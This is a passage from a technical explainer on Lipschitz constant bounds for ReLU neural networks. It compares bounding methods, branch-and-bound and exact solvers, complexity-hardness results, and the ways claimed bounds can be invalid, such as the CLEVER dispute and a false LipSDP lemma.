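In the smallest box, both methods are exact to the digits shown. As the box grows, more neurons become unstable and the bounds loosen. At radius 0.2, both are worse than global bounds on the same network, which are 33.02 for the product of norms and 27.27 for LipSDP after conversion from the Euclidean norm. So the running network's 6 against 4 is not peculiar to a hand-made example.

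Depth has a similar effect. On an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, RecurJac's bound was 195, the product of norms was 181, and the new lines gave 36. But on a two-layer network, RecurJac was slightly tighter, at 15.45 against 16.00. The new lines can't give a looser result than RecurJac if both methods start from the same pre-activation bounds, so the two programs presumably computed those bounds differently.

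For image classifiers, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over 100 test images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
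| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

RecurJac's original program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues reimplemented its relaxation in their own program. Computing the new bounds took about 30 seconds per image on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Retraining the two MNIST networks from five random starting points gave similar ratios, so the improvement there does not depend on one favorable starting point.

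On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound is nearly 350 times smaller than the product, but it is still above a million. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then under this bound, changing every pixel by 1/255 could move a score by about 4,100. The bound is sound but almost certainly vacuous. How loose it is remains unknown, because no method computed the true Lipschitz constant of these networks.

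The MNIST bound of 688 is somewhat useful. If the top score leads by 10, the test for a single constant covering all scores gives a radius of 10 / (2 · 688), or about 0.007, which is nearly two grey levels. This radius is valid provided that the box used to compute the bound is at least that large.

### What has changed since 2022

Shi and colleagues reported that their method did not scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers and covered only the largest-coordinate norm. They expected linear bounds to become much looser for the Euclidean norm, because these bounds suit boxes better than balls.

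*SDP-CROWN* (2025) lets bound propagation use a limit on the Euclidean length of a layer's pre-activation vector as well as a range for each pre-activation. It bounds the network's outputs, not its slopes, but tighter pre-activation bounds over a ball leave fewer ReLU slopes uncertain. Xu and Sivaranjani's method bounds local Euclidean Lipschitz constants directly by solving a sequence of small semidefinite problems.

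Other work has extended the slope bounds to smooth activation functions, whose slopes vary continuously with the pre-activation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses them in a safety proof. A control barrier function certifies that a controlled system, such as a robot, stays within a safe set, and the proof depends on the function's gradient. Earlier work bounded this gradient by a backward pass with intervals. The 2025 method puts linear bounds on each layer's Jacobian and then relaxes the products between layers, where both factors vary. The linear bounds matter less for a ReLU, because an unstable ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing gradually.

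### Proving that an output only rises

A Lipschitz bound uses only the sizes of the slopes, but the same computation also gives their signs. If a slope's lower bound is positive throughout a convex region, the output rises whenever that input rises and the others stay fixed. In the running network, linear pre-activation bounds put the slope in x2 between 1 and 2, so the output always rises with x2 in the box. The slope in x1 lies between 0 and 1, so the output never falls as x1 rises. With interval pre-activation bounds, both slope ranges extend below zero, so neither conclusion follows.

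Shi and colleagues applied this test to a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its whole range in the data and kept the others fixed. They then checked the sign of the slope of the high-income score. The table gives the number of people for whom each method proved that the score only rises:

| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
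|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 95 | 98 |
| Education | 55 | 58 |
| Age | 32 | 40 |
| Capital loss | 4 | 7 |
| Capital gain | 0 | 5 |

Neither method proved for anyone that the score only falls. The low counts for capital gain and loss could mean that the score both rises and falls over those ranges, or that the slope bounds are too loose to determine the slope's sign. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in these features, but a failed proof cannot establish that.

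If a slope keeps the same sign throughout a region, the region also cannot contain a stationary point, which is a point where every slope is zero. Zhang and colleagues used RecurJac to find regions that provably contain no such point. The radius of these regions shrank steadily as networks became deeper.

### Local bounds from norms, and which pairs they cover

Pre-activation ranges can also be used to find the neurons that are always off in the region. Deleting these neurons and then multiplying layer norms, as in the global product, gives a local bound with less computation than bounding every slope separately. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) tightens this local product with a method called local LipLT, which splits each activation into a linear part d·z and a remainder. For an unstable ReLU with d = ½, the remainder is |z|/2, whose slope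 is at most ½ in absolute value.

For one hidden layer with input weights W and output weights V, the bound is

‖V‖ · ‖E·W‖ + ‖V·D·W‖,

where the diagonal matrix D holds the numbers d and E holds the largest absolute slope of each remainder. The second term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so opposite effects can cancel in it. If every d is half of its neuron's largest slope, the result is provably never looser than the local product. The midpoint of each neuron's slope range seems a more natural choice, but it lacks this guarantee. In an example by Sharifi and Fazlyab, the midpoint gives 6.55, while the local product is 6.22 and half the largest slope gives 6.08.

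In the running network's box, the output is z3, so V = (1, −1). The local product is 2 · 2 = 4 in the largest-coordinate norm. With d = ½ for both remaining neurons, the first term is 2 · 1 = 2. The second term is half the norm of (0, 2), or 1. The bound is therefore 3, between the local product and the exact constant. Sharifi and Fazlyab assume smooth activations because they also bound second derivatives. Their Lipschitz argument uses only the range of each activation's slopes, so it also holds for ReLUs. It applies to any two inputs in the region, so the bound holds over the whole region.

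Some papers use the term "local Lipschitz constant" for a weaker quantity. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, fix one nominal input c and ask only that

‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − c‖

for every x in the region. This allows tighter factors. Suppose a pre-activation is −1 at the nominal input and can rise to at most 1. Its ReLU output then rises by at most 1 while the pre-activation rises by 2, so the factor is ½ at most, although the ReLU's slope may reach 1 along the way. Avant and Morgansen combine such factors with the weights of each layer and multiply the results. Their method runs on AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers, where its bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from the global product.

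A bound of this kind is enough for a robustness certificate at c, which compares every input only with c, but not for claims that compare two other inputs. Take f(x) = ReLU(10x − 9) with nominal input 0 and x between −1 and 1. The output is 0 up to x = 0.9 and reaches 1 at x = 1, so it never differs from f(0) by more than the distance from x to 0, and L = 1 is valid at 0. But between 0.9 and 1 the output rises with slope 10. Someone who reused L = 1 for a certificate centred at 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the output stays below 0.2 up to x = 1.

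RecurJac, local LipLT, and the methods of Shi and colleagues and of Xu and Sivaranjani all cover every pair of inputs in the region. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) defines its constant for a target input, so a user should check which pairs it covers before reusing the number elsewhere. Ebihara and colleagues compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming and use the dual problem to derive a test that can confirm the bound is exact. These programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the researchers first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the target input.

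## Splitting into cases, and the cost of the exact constant

An unstable neuron loosens a Lipschitz bound because its slope could be anything from 0 to 1. *Branch and bound* removes this uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases. The program picks an unstable neuron, computes one bound with the neuron fixed on and another with it fixed off, and keeps the larger. It can split either case again on another neuron, until the bound is tight enough or time runs out.

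In the box around (1, 0.5), linear pre-activation bounds leave only neuron 2 of the running network unstable. Interval arithmetic on the slopes then gives the bound 3, because it adds the largest values of two slopes that never peak together. Splitting on neuron 2 gives two cases:

- With neuron 2 on, the slopes are 0 and 2, and their sum is 2.
- With neuron 2 off, the slopes are 1 and 1, and their sum is again 2.

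The larger of the two is 2, the exact local constant. Interval arithmetic does not loosen the bound within either case, because no unknown factor is left.

Keeping the larger bound is sound because every input in the box has neuron 2 on, off or exactly at its kink. At the kink, every possible gradient is an average of gradients from the two cases, and the norm of an average never exceeds the larger of the two norms. The bound therefore covers every slope in the box and, because the box is convex, also covers pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the border.

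### Stopping early, and measuring what is left

Twenty unstable neurons can produce 2²⁰ cases, more than a million, but a program can stop long before examining them all. It keeps a list of cases that together cover the region, with a bound for each, and the largest bound on the list is valid for the whole region. Suppose the initial bound is 9 and the first split gives 7 and 4. Splitting the case with 7 gives 6 and 5. The bounds on the list are now 6, 5 and 4, so the bound for the region is 6. Stopping earlier would have given 9 or 7, which are looser but equally valid.

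Two precautions keep this true. The program may remove a case from the list only after it has bounded both halves, since a missing half could contain the steepest slope. If a half gets a looser bound than the case it came from, the program should keep the original case's bound for that half, since it still holds there.

To limit how much a longer run could improve the upper bound, the program can compute a lower bound from gradients at sampled points. At any point where no pre-activation is zero, the gradient is the network's actual slope, so its norm can't exceed the Lipschitz constant. In the running example, the gradient at (1, 0.5) is (0, 2), which gives a lower bound of 2. The constant therefore lies between 2 and 3 before the split. After the split, both bounds are 2, so the constant is exactly 2.

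The program can also drop any case whose upper bound is below the lower bound, because the steepest slope cannot be there. Splittgerber (2026) tested this in *ExLipBaB* on a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, trained to predict wine quality. Five million grid points gave a lower bound of 1.677 in under three seconds, while the exact constant was 1.74. The program then stored far fewer cases but needed just as many steps, because it always splits the case with the largest upper bound and would never have reached the dropped cases.

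Sampling can also fall far short of the exact constant. On a larger wine network, the same number of points gave 1.629, while the exact constant was 4.23. Compared with that sample, even an exact upper bound would have looked 2.6 times too large. Jordan and Dimakis found that the largest gradient among random points was on average 42% below the true constant for one group of small networks and 33% below for another. A small gap between the lower and upper bounds therefore proves that the upper bound is tight, but a large gap may come from a loose upper bound or a poor sample.

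### What to recompute after a split

Shi and colleagues added branch and bound to their linear slope bounds. Their program estimates how much splitting each neuron would help, and splits the neuron with the highest score next. The score is the area between the two lines around the neuron's uncertain product, multiplied by that product's weight in the final bound. A split would reduce this area to zero. The program processes many cases at once.

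The program splits a neuron with pre-activation range [l, u] into two cases, one with the range from l to −10⁻⁹ and the other with the range from 10⁻⁹ to u. The split is sound even though neither range includes pre-activations very close to zero, because the program uses the new ranges only to set the neuron's slope to 0 or 1. It leaves the ranges of all other neurons unchanged, and those hold for every input in the region. For example, if an input gives the neuron a pre-activation of 10⁻¹⁰, the neuron is on, and the bound for the "on" case covers that input.

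The gap would matter if the program used the new range to tighten the bounds on other neurons. Take

ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.01 − x),

which has slope 2 between 0 and 0.01 and slope 1 elsewhere. Suppose a program splits on the first neuron but leaves a gap of 0.01 on each side of zero. In the "on" case x is at least 0.01, so the second neuron is off and the slope is 1. In the "off" case x is at most −0.01, so the second neuron is on and the slope is again 1. The program returns 1, half the true constant, because the steep piece lies inside the gap.

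*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* proves in general that keeping every pre-activation at least some margin away from zero gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and that a larger margin can only decrease this bound. For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), the bound drops from 1 to 0 once the margin exceeds 1. A program that tightens other neurons' bounds should therefore split at exactly zero and include zero in both cases.

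Leaving the other ranges unchanged is safe, but it can make the bound looser. Suppose the program starts from interval bounds on the running network, which leave neurons 2, 3 and 4 unstable. Splitting on all three gives eight cases. In one of them every neuron is on, the slopes are (2, 2) and the bound is 4. No input in the box produces this pattern, but with unchanged ranges the program can't rule it out, so the bound stays at 4 even after all three splits. If the program recomputes the ranges, it only needs to split on neuron 2. Once neuron 2 is fixed, z3 and z4 are affine functions of the input, and their exact ranges show that neuron 3 is on and neuron 4 is off in both cases, so the bound is 2.

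The published results fit this explanation. The table gives the bounds that Shi and colleagues computed with up to 60 seconds of splitting. The first three networks have 16 inputs and layers of 32 neurons, and the MNIST numbers are averages over 100 images.

| Network | Without splitting | With splitting | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 2 layers | 16.00 | 15.42 | 15.42 |
| Synthetic data, 4 layers | 13.24 | 12.36 | 12.32 |
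| Synthetic data, 8 layers | 35.64 | 30.32 | unknown |
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 688 | 397 | unknown |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 5,473 | 5,459 | unknown |

On the four-layer network, the run ended after 16 seconds, well before the limit, presumably because nothing was left to split. The bound was still slightly above the exact constant. The original ranges allow activation patterns that no input can produce, which would explain the difference.

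Splitting lowered the bound by 42% on the fully connected MNIST network but by only 0.3% on the convolutional one. Each split fixes the state of one neuron in one case. The overall bound is the largest bound of any case, so it falls only when the program has lowered the bound for every case near that maximum. If hundreds of neurons contribute similar amounts, a minute of splitting hardly changes the maximum. For such networks, the time is probably better spent on tightening the pre-activation bounds.

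### Methods that compute the exact constant

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the pre-activation z lies in [l, u], inequalities such as

l · (1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u · a

connect the two. For neuron 2, a = 1 restricts z2 to values between 0 and 1.5, and a = 0 restricts it to values between −0.5 and 0. Similar inequalities describe the products of slopes and on–off variables in the backward pass. The solver then maximizes the norm of the gradient over all inputs in the region. Impossible patterns drop out because no input satisfies their inequalities.

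The method needs valid bounds on every pre-activation and slope before it starts. It is exact for networks in general position. For other networks, such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it may overestimate the constant. Jordan and Dimakis cover input changes measured by the largest absolute coordinate or by the sum of absolute coordinates.

LipBaB, which Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan published in 2021, instead splits the input region directly, and it works for any p-norm. Splittgerber extended it from ReLU networks to all continuous piecewise linear ones, including networks with max-pooling or with the MaxMin activation. The extended method, ExLipBaB, works as follows:

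1. Find the first layer that still contains an unstable neuron, and pick one such neuron. All earlier layers are affine in the current case, so this neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input.
2. Split on the neuron. For a ReLU, each half adds one linear inequality to the description of the region.
3. Discard a half if no input satisfies all its inequalities. Otherwise, check which other neurons have become stable.
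4. Bound the slopes in each remaining half with interval arithmetic. If no unstable neuron is left, the network is affine there and a single matrix norm gives the exact constant for that half.
5. Continue with the case that has the largest bound, until the upper and lower bounds meet or their ratio is small enough for the user.

As a check, Splittgerber recomputed the constants of four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper and matched them to more than ten decimal places in three norms.

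The table shows how long the exact methods took. The sizes list the inputs, hidden layers and outputs. All ExLipBaB rows are for global constants in the Euclidean norm.

| Method and activation | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP, ReLU | 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | 69 seconds on average |
| LipMIP, ReLU | 10, 20, 30, 20, 2 | 39 seconds on average |
| ExLipBaB, ReLU | 9, 16, 16, 1 | 21 seconds |
| ExLipBaB, ReLU | 11, 12, 12, 1 | 37 seconds |
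| ExLipBaB, ReLU | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 10.9 hours |
| ExLipBaB, ReLU | 11, 24, 24, 1 | unfinished after 12 hours |
| ExLipBaB, MaxMin | 11, 24, 24, 1 | 6 minutes |
| ExLipBaB, MaxMin | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | unfinished after 24 hours |

Network size alone does not predict these running times well. The network with 24 hidden neurons took longer than the one with 32, and Splittgerber suspects that harder datasets lead to networks with more affine pieces. On two of the architectures, the computation finished for only one of the two activations, and it was a different activation each time.

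Shrinking the input region cuts the running time more reliably. For the MaxMin network with 24 neurons per layer, ExLipBaB took 5 seconds when every input could vary between −0.1 and 0.1, 40 seconds for twice that range and 136 seconds for four times that range. The local Lipschitz constants were 3.32, 3.61 and 4.12, and the global constant was 4.23. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with LipMIP, which took 8 seconds for a box of radius 0.01 and 404 seconds for radius 0.05 on their network with 64 neurons per layer.

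An interrupted exact method still returns a valid bound, but that bound may be worse than one from a much simpler method. On the fully connected MNIST network, LipMIP's bound averaged 14,219 after two minutes, while interrupted LipBaB runs gave 948. The product of the layers' norms, which takes almost no time to compute, is 3,257. On the eight-layer synthetic network, LipMIP's bound after 1,000 seconds was 18,938, about a hundred times the product. A mixed-integer solver starts from a relaxation in which the on–off variables may take any value between 0 and 1. On deep networks this relaxation can be extremely loose, and the solver needs many splits to tighten the bound. When an exact method has a time limit, also computing the product and keeping the smaller number ensures that the result is never worse than the product.

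### Why no fast method can be exact on every network

These running times reflect a limit on all algorithms. Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial* time, meaning at most a fixed power of the size of its input. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which contains thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

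Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. The problem is hard even with a single output. If neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weight vᵢ, the gradient is the sum of the vectors vᵢ·wᵢ over the neurons that are on. When the weight vectors wᵢ are linearly independent, some input produces every on–off pattern, so the Lipschitz constant is the greatest length of any sum of a subset of these vectors. Whether a vector lengthens or shortens the sum depends on which others are in it, so one can't choose the subset neuron by neuron. The squared length is a convex quadratic function of the on–off variables, which range over a hypercube. Maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing a concave quadratic function, the NP-hard problem that Scaman and Virmaux used in their proof.

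This left open whether a fast method could approximate the constant closely. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that none can when input changes are measured by the largest coordinate or by the sum of absolute coordinates. They related the constant to the size of a graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. This size is one of the hardest quantities to approximate, and a good approximation of the Lipschitz constant would give a good approximation of it. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee an approximation factor much smaller than the size of the network's description. The proof assumes the *exponential time hypothesis*, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

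A result from 2025 removed even that factor. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, explain how it follows from the hardness of a simpler question, whether the output g of a two-layer network is ever positive. This question is NP-hard even for networks without biases. Applying one more ReLU to the output of such a network gives the three-layer network ReLU(g). If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If g is positive somewhere, ReLU(g) is positive there but 0 at the origin, so its constant is above 0. An upper bound within any finite factor of the constant would have to be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would answer the NP-hard question.

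### Few inputs do not remove the difficulty

Many practical networks, such as controllers, have only a few inputs. For a fixed number of inputs, an exact method can list every activation region and take the largest gradient norm. With d inputs, n neurons per hidden layer and ℓ layers, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)·d) steps, each taking polynomial time. For two layers, 1,000 neurons and five inputs, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. Froese and colleagues proved that this can't be improved much for a fixed number of layers, because the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs if the exponential time hypothesis holds.

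Their proof for two-layer networks starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours. It is hard to determine whether one can choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex corresponds to a number that the input for its colour can take. The output is a sum of gadgets, small groups of neurons that produce narrow spikes:

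- One gadget per colour is positive only near the numbers of that colour's vertices.
- One gadget per pair of colours is positive only if the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge. The vertex numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, and the sum therefore identifies the edge.

There are T = k + k·(k − 1)/2 gadgets, and all of them can be positive at once only if the desired choice of vertices exists. Froese and colleagues turned this into a statement about slopes by adding an input y that shifts all the others by T·y. Each gadget then contributes 8T to the slope in y on the rising side of its spike. If the choice exists, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². If not, then at every point at least one gadget is flat, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, T is 6, so the constant is either at least 288 or at most 280, and computing it exactly determines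 whether the choice exists.

This construction also works for every p-norm, whereas the argument from the longest sum does not. If input changes are measured by the sum of the absolute values of their coordinates, only the largest slope along a single coordinate matters. When every on–off pattern occurs, that slope is easy to maximize by turning on exactly the neurons that contribute to it with the same sign. The problem can then be hard only if it is hard to determine which patterns occur, and the graph in this construction makes that hard.

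For three layers, the same limit on the exponent applies to approximating the constant within any factor. If the number of layers is unlimited, approximating it within any factor is NP-hard even with a single input. The first layers of such a network can split one number into its digits, and each digit then acts as a separate input to the later layers.

These results do not apply to some restricted networks. A network is *input-convex* if all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. The gradients of such a network and all their averages form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Hertrich and Loho showed in 2024 that this polytope has a short description, and Froese and colleagues used that description to compute the Lipschitz constant by linear programming. If input changes are measured by the sum of absolute coordinates, 2d linear programs give the exact constant, two for each of the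 d inputs. If they are measured by the largest absolute coordinate, the method needs one linear program for each combination of signs, or 2ᵈ in total, which is feasible for ten inputs but not for a hundred.

### What hardness implies for sound bounds

If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial-time method that always returns a sound bound, and for any factor, there is a three-layer network on which the bound exceeds the true constant by more than that factor. Better relaxations can make such networks rarer or more unusual, but they cannot eliminate them while still running in polynomial time.

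The proof uses networks whose constant may be 0. When it is 0, any positive bound is infinitely many times too large, even a useful one such as 0.001. The argument also works with a constant of 1. Multiplying ReLU(g) by a very large number and adding the input x1 to the output gives a network whose constant, in the largest-coordinate norm, is 1 if g is never positive and enormous otherwise. A fast sound method cannot reliably tell the two cases apart, so it has to return an enormous bound on some networks with constant 1.

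These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that bounds are loose on the networks people train. The networks in the proofs encode graphs or logical formulas in carefully placed spikes. Training is not designed to produce such structures, but no theorem rules them out.

Where exact constants are available, fast bounds on trained networks range from nearly exact to several times too large. In Splittgerber's tests, a sound version of LipSDP was 6% above the exact constant on a ReLU network and 3%, 11% and 97% above it on three MaxMin networks. Jordan and Dimakis found that Fast-Lip was 63% too high on average for networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and 388% too high for networks trained on synthetic data. In another of their experiments, the errors of the compared methods grew during training, so a method's error on a freshly initialized network may understate its error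 on the trained one.

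## Invalid bounds and how to detect them

A claimed Lipschitz bound can be below the true constant if the method only sampled slopes, if the bound is used outside the region where it holds, or if a proof or program contains an error. Power iteration can also cause this because it approaches a spectral norm from below, as can rounding, which the next section covers. These failures show up in different ways, so a test that detects one may miss another.

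### Too few samples

If we widen the running network's box around (1, 0.5) to radius 1, x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from −0.5 to 1.5. All four neurons are on where x1 is above 1.75 and x2 is above −0.25. The two absolute slopes add up to 4 in this strip and to at most 2 elsewhere in the box. The strip measures 0.25 by 1.75, which is 7/64 of the box, or about 11%. If we compute gradients at ten random points in the box, the probability that all ten points fall outside the strip is (57/64)¹⁰, or about 31%.

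Someone who takes L = 2 from such a sample computes an upper bound of 1.5 + 2 · 1 = 3.5 and wrongly certifies that the output stays below 3.8. The output is 4 at the corner (2, 1.5).

Forty samples reduce the chance of missing the strip to 1%, but taking more samples soon stops working as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network with 20 inputs is steep only where every input is in the top quarter of its range. That corner fills 4⁻²⁰ of the box, about one part in a trillion, so a million samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it.

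If an estimate keeps rising as the sample grows, or differs between random seeds, the sample is too small. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the sample is large enough, because with the 20 inputs nearly every run would return the same wrong number. A better search uses an optimizer to find pairs of points that increase the ratio of output change to input change, but the result is still only a lower bound on the constant.

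### A valid bound outside its region

A correct bound can produce the same false certificate if it is used outside the region where it holds. L = 2 is the exact constant for the box of radius 0.5. Applied to the box of radius 1, it again gives an output bound of 3.5 and falsely certifies that the output stays below 3.8. Checking L = 2 on the smaller box would not reveal the error.

As with the radius of 1.75 in the first section, the warning sign is a certified radius larger than the region. Here the margin is 3.8 − 1.5 = 2.3, and 2.3 / 2 = 1.15. The remedy is to cap the result at the region's radius R:

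certified radius = min(margin / L, R).

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library for testing models against adversarial inputs, applies this cap to the CLEVER score because the estimated constant may not hold for larger changes. A larger R raises the cap but may also raise L, so the largest region does not always give the largest certificate:

| Radius of the region | Exact constant | Margin / L | Certified radius |
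|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

The output first reaches 3.8 at a distance of 0.95, so all three certificates are true.

Retraining causes a similar error, since a bound is computed for one set of weights and may not hold for another. A program can catch both mistakes if it stores the region, the norms and a fingerprint of the weights with every bound and rejects the bound when any of them differs from the current one.

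### CLEVER and the dispute about it

CLEVER tries to make up for limited sampling with statistics. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes it as an "efficient estimator" of a lower bound on the input change needed to alter a decision. For one competing class, the method works as follows:

1. Draw batches of random points within distance R of the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at every point, measure it in the dual norm, and keep only the largest value from each batch.
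3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Such a distribution has a largest possible value, and the fitted one serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate and cap the result at R.

The score for the input is the smallest result over all competing classes.

Step 3 relies on extreme value theory. If the distribution of the rescaled batch maxima approaches a fixed limit as the batches grow, that limit belongs to one of three families. As Luo and colleagues explain, CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family and estimates its right end-point. This estimate can exceed the largest sampled slope, but it may be above or below the true constant, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

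The extrapolation works best if slopes become gradually rarer towards the maximum. A ReLU network has finitely many gradients, and the steepest may be far above the rest. In the running network's box of radius 1, the gradient's size is 0, 2 or 4, and a sample of only 0s and 2s gives no evidence that 4 occurs. Large networks have so many pieces that their slopes may look continuous, which makes the extrapolation more plausible, but the samples still give no evidence of a rare steep piece that none of them reaches.

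Goodfellow attacked CLEVER with the staircase described in the first section. A one-input version computes 10x after rounding x to steps of 0.01, with each jump replaced by a ramp one-millionth as wide as a step. The result stays within 0.1 of 10x, but its slope is 10 million on the ramps and zero elsewhere. If CLEVER samples ten thousand gradients at random, there is a 99% chance that all of them are zero. In that case, it treats the function as constant and returns the highest possible score, R.

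Goodfellow also objected that computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so every function they compute is either constant or discontinuous. The theory behind CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz continuous function, so it never strictly applies. In practice, a saturated sigmoid neuron can have a gradient so small that it rounds to zero, which hides steepness just as the staircase does.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know whether the network contains a staircase. The designers can keep the staircase when computing outputs but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, which restores the slope of 10. Weng and colleagues added that CLEVER takes gradients of the raw class scores, which avoids saturation at the output, and that many random samples are likely to fall outside small areas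 with misleading gradients.

They tested the reply on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using 200 batches of 1,024 points per image. One version of the classifier reduced the colours to 3 bits per channel and another compressed the image as a JPEG, both of which hide gradients. With the runner-up as the competing class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with fewer colours and 0.115 with compression, so hiding the gradients did not inflate the score. An attack on the same images needed an average change of 0.206, and the average scores were all below this, as lower bounds should be.

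The reply is convincing for staircases that the user knows about. In the one-input example, the resulting value of 10 is even more useful than the true constant of 10 million, because 10 describes every movement larger than a few steps, while a sound certificate based on 10 million would be vacuous. But the reply does not answer the general objection, because a user who doesn't know that something hides the gradients gets no warning. The comparison with attacks doesn't answer it either, because a smaller change than the one an attack finds may also work, and a safe average can hide individual images whose scores are too high. CLEVER is therefore reasonable for comparing models during development but cannot support a certificate.

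Comparing the staircase's outputs at two points would have shown that the Lipschitz estimate of zero was wrong. For two points 0.5 apart, the output change is about 10 times the input change. This check needs no gradients, so it still works when they are hidden.

### A false lemma in LipSDP

A method can also come with a published proof and still be unsound. This happened to LipSDP-Network, the version of LipSDP that couples pairs of neurons and that Fazlyab and colleagues described as the most accurate. The false lemma behind it starts from a true fact. If two neurons have pre-activations a and b at the same input, then

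(ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)) · ((a − b) − (ReLU(a) − ReLU(b))) ≥ 0.

A Lipschitz proof compares two inputs, so the lemma makes the corresponding claim about changes. Let p1 and p2 be the changes in the two pre-activations from one input to the other, and e1 and e2 the changes in the two ReLU outputs. The lemma asserts that

(e1 − e2) · ((p1 − p2) − (e1 − e2)) ≥ 0.

The effect of a change in a ReLU's pre-activation depends on where the change starts. If two pre-activations rise by the same amount, one staying below zero and the other staying above it, only the second ReLU's output changes.

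Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the lemma with two neurons whose pre-activations are −1.5 and 0 at one input, and 0 and 1 at the other. The pre-activations rise by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The left-hand side is (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, which is negative. (Their paper prints −2 for twice this value, which should be −3, but only the sign matters.)

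They also gave a network for which the resulting bound is wrong. It has two hidden neurons with the tanh activation, an S-shaped function whose slope also lies between 0 and 1:

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This function differs from the cosine of x by at most 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, but LipSDP-Network accepts every positive number as a Lipschitz bound, including those smaller than that slope.

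The ramp ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), which has a true constant of 1, fails for the same reason. If x changes by d, both pre-activations change by d, so p1 − p2 is zero. The lemma then says that −(e1 − e2)² is at least zero, which is possible only if the two outputs always change equally and the ramp is flat. With the coupling multiplier set to 1 and the others to 0, the expression that must never be positive is

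(e1 − e2)² − ρd² − 2·(e1 − e2)² = −(e1 − e2)² − ρd².

It is never positive for any ρ above zero, so √ρ can be as small as one likes.

The other two versions, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, are sound because they constrain each neuron separately, so the bounds that Fazlyab and colleagues published for them are unaffected. For the ramp, with both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, their expression is −(d − e1 − e2)², and they return the exact constant, 1.

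The fault was easy to mistake for progress because adding a constraint to a relaxation, whether true or false, can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the coupled bounds almost coincided with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and took this as a sign of accuracy. On the cosine network, a single gradient exposes the error, because the slope at x = −1 is 0.93, which exceeds the faulty bound. On networks where the faulty bound happened to stay above the true constant, sampling gradients would not have revealed the error.

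### Faults in verifiers

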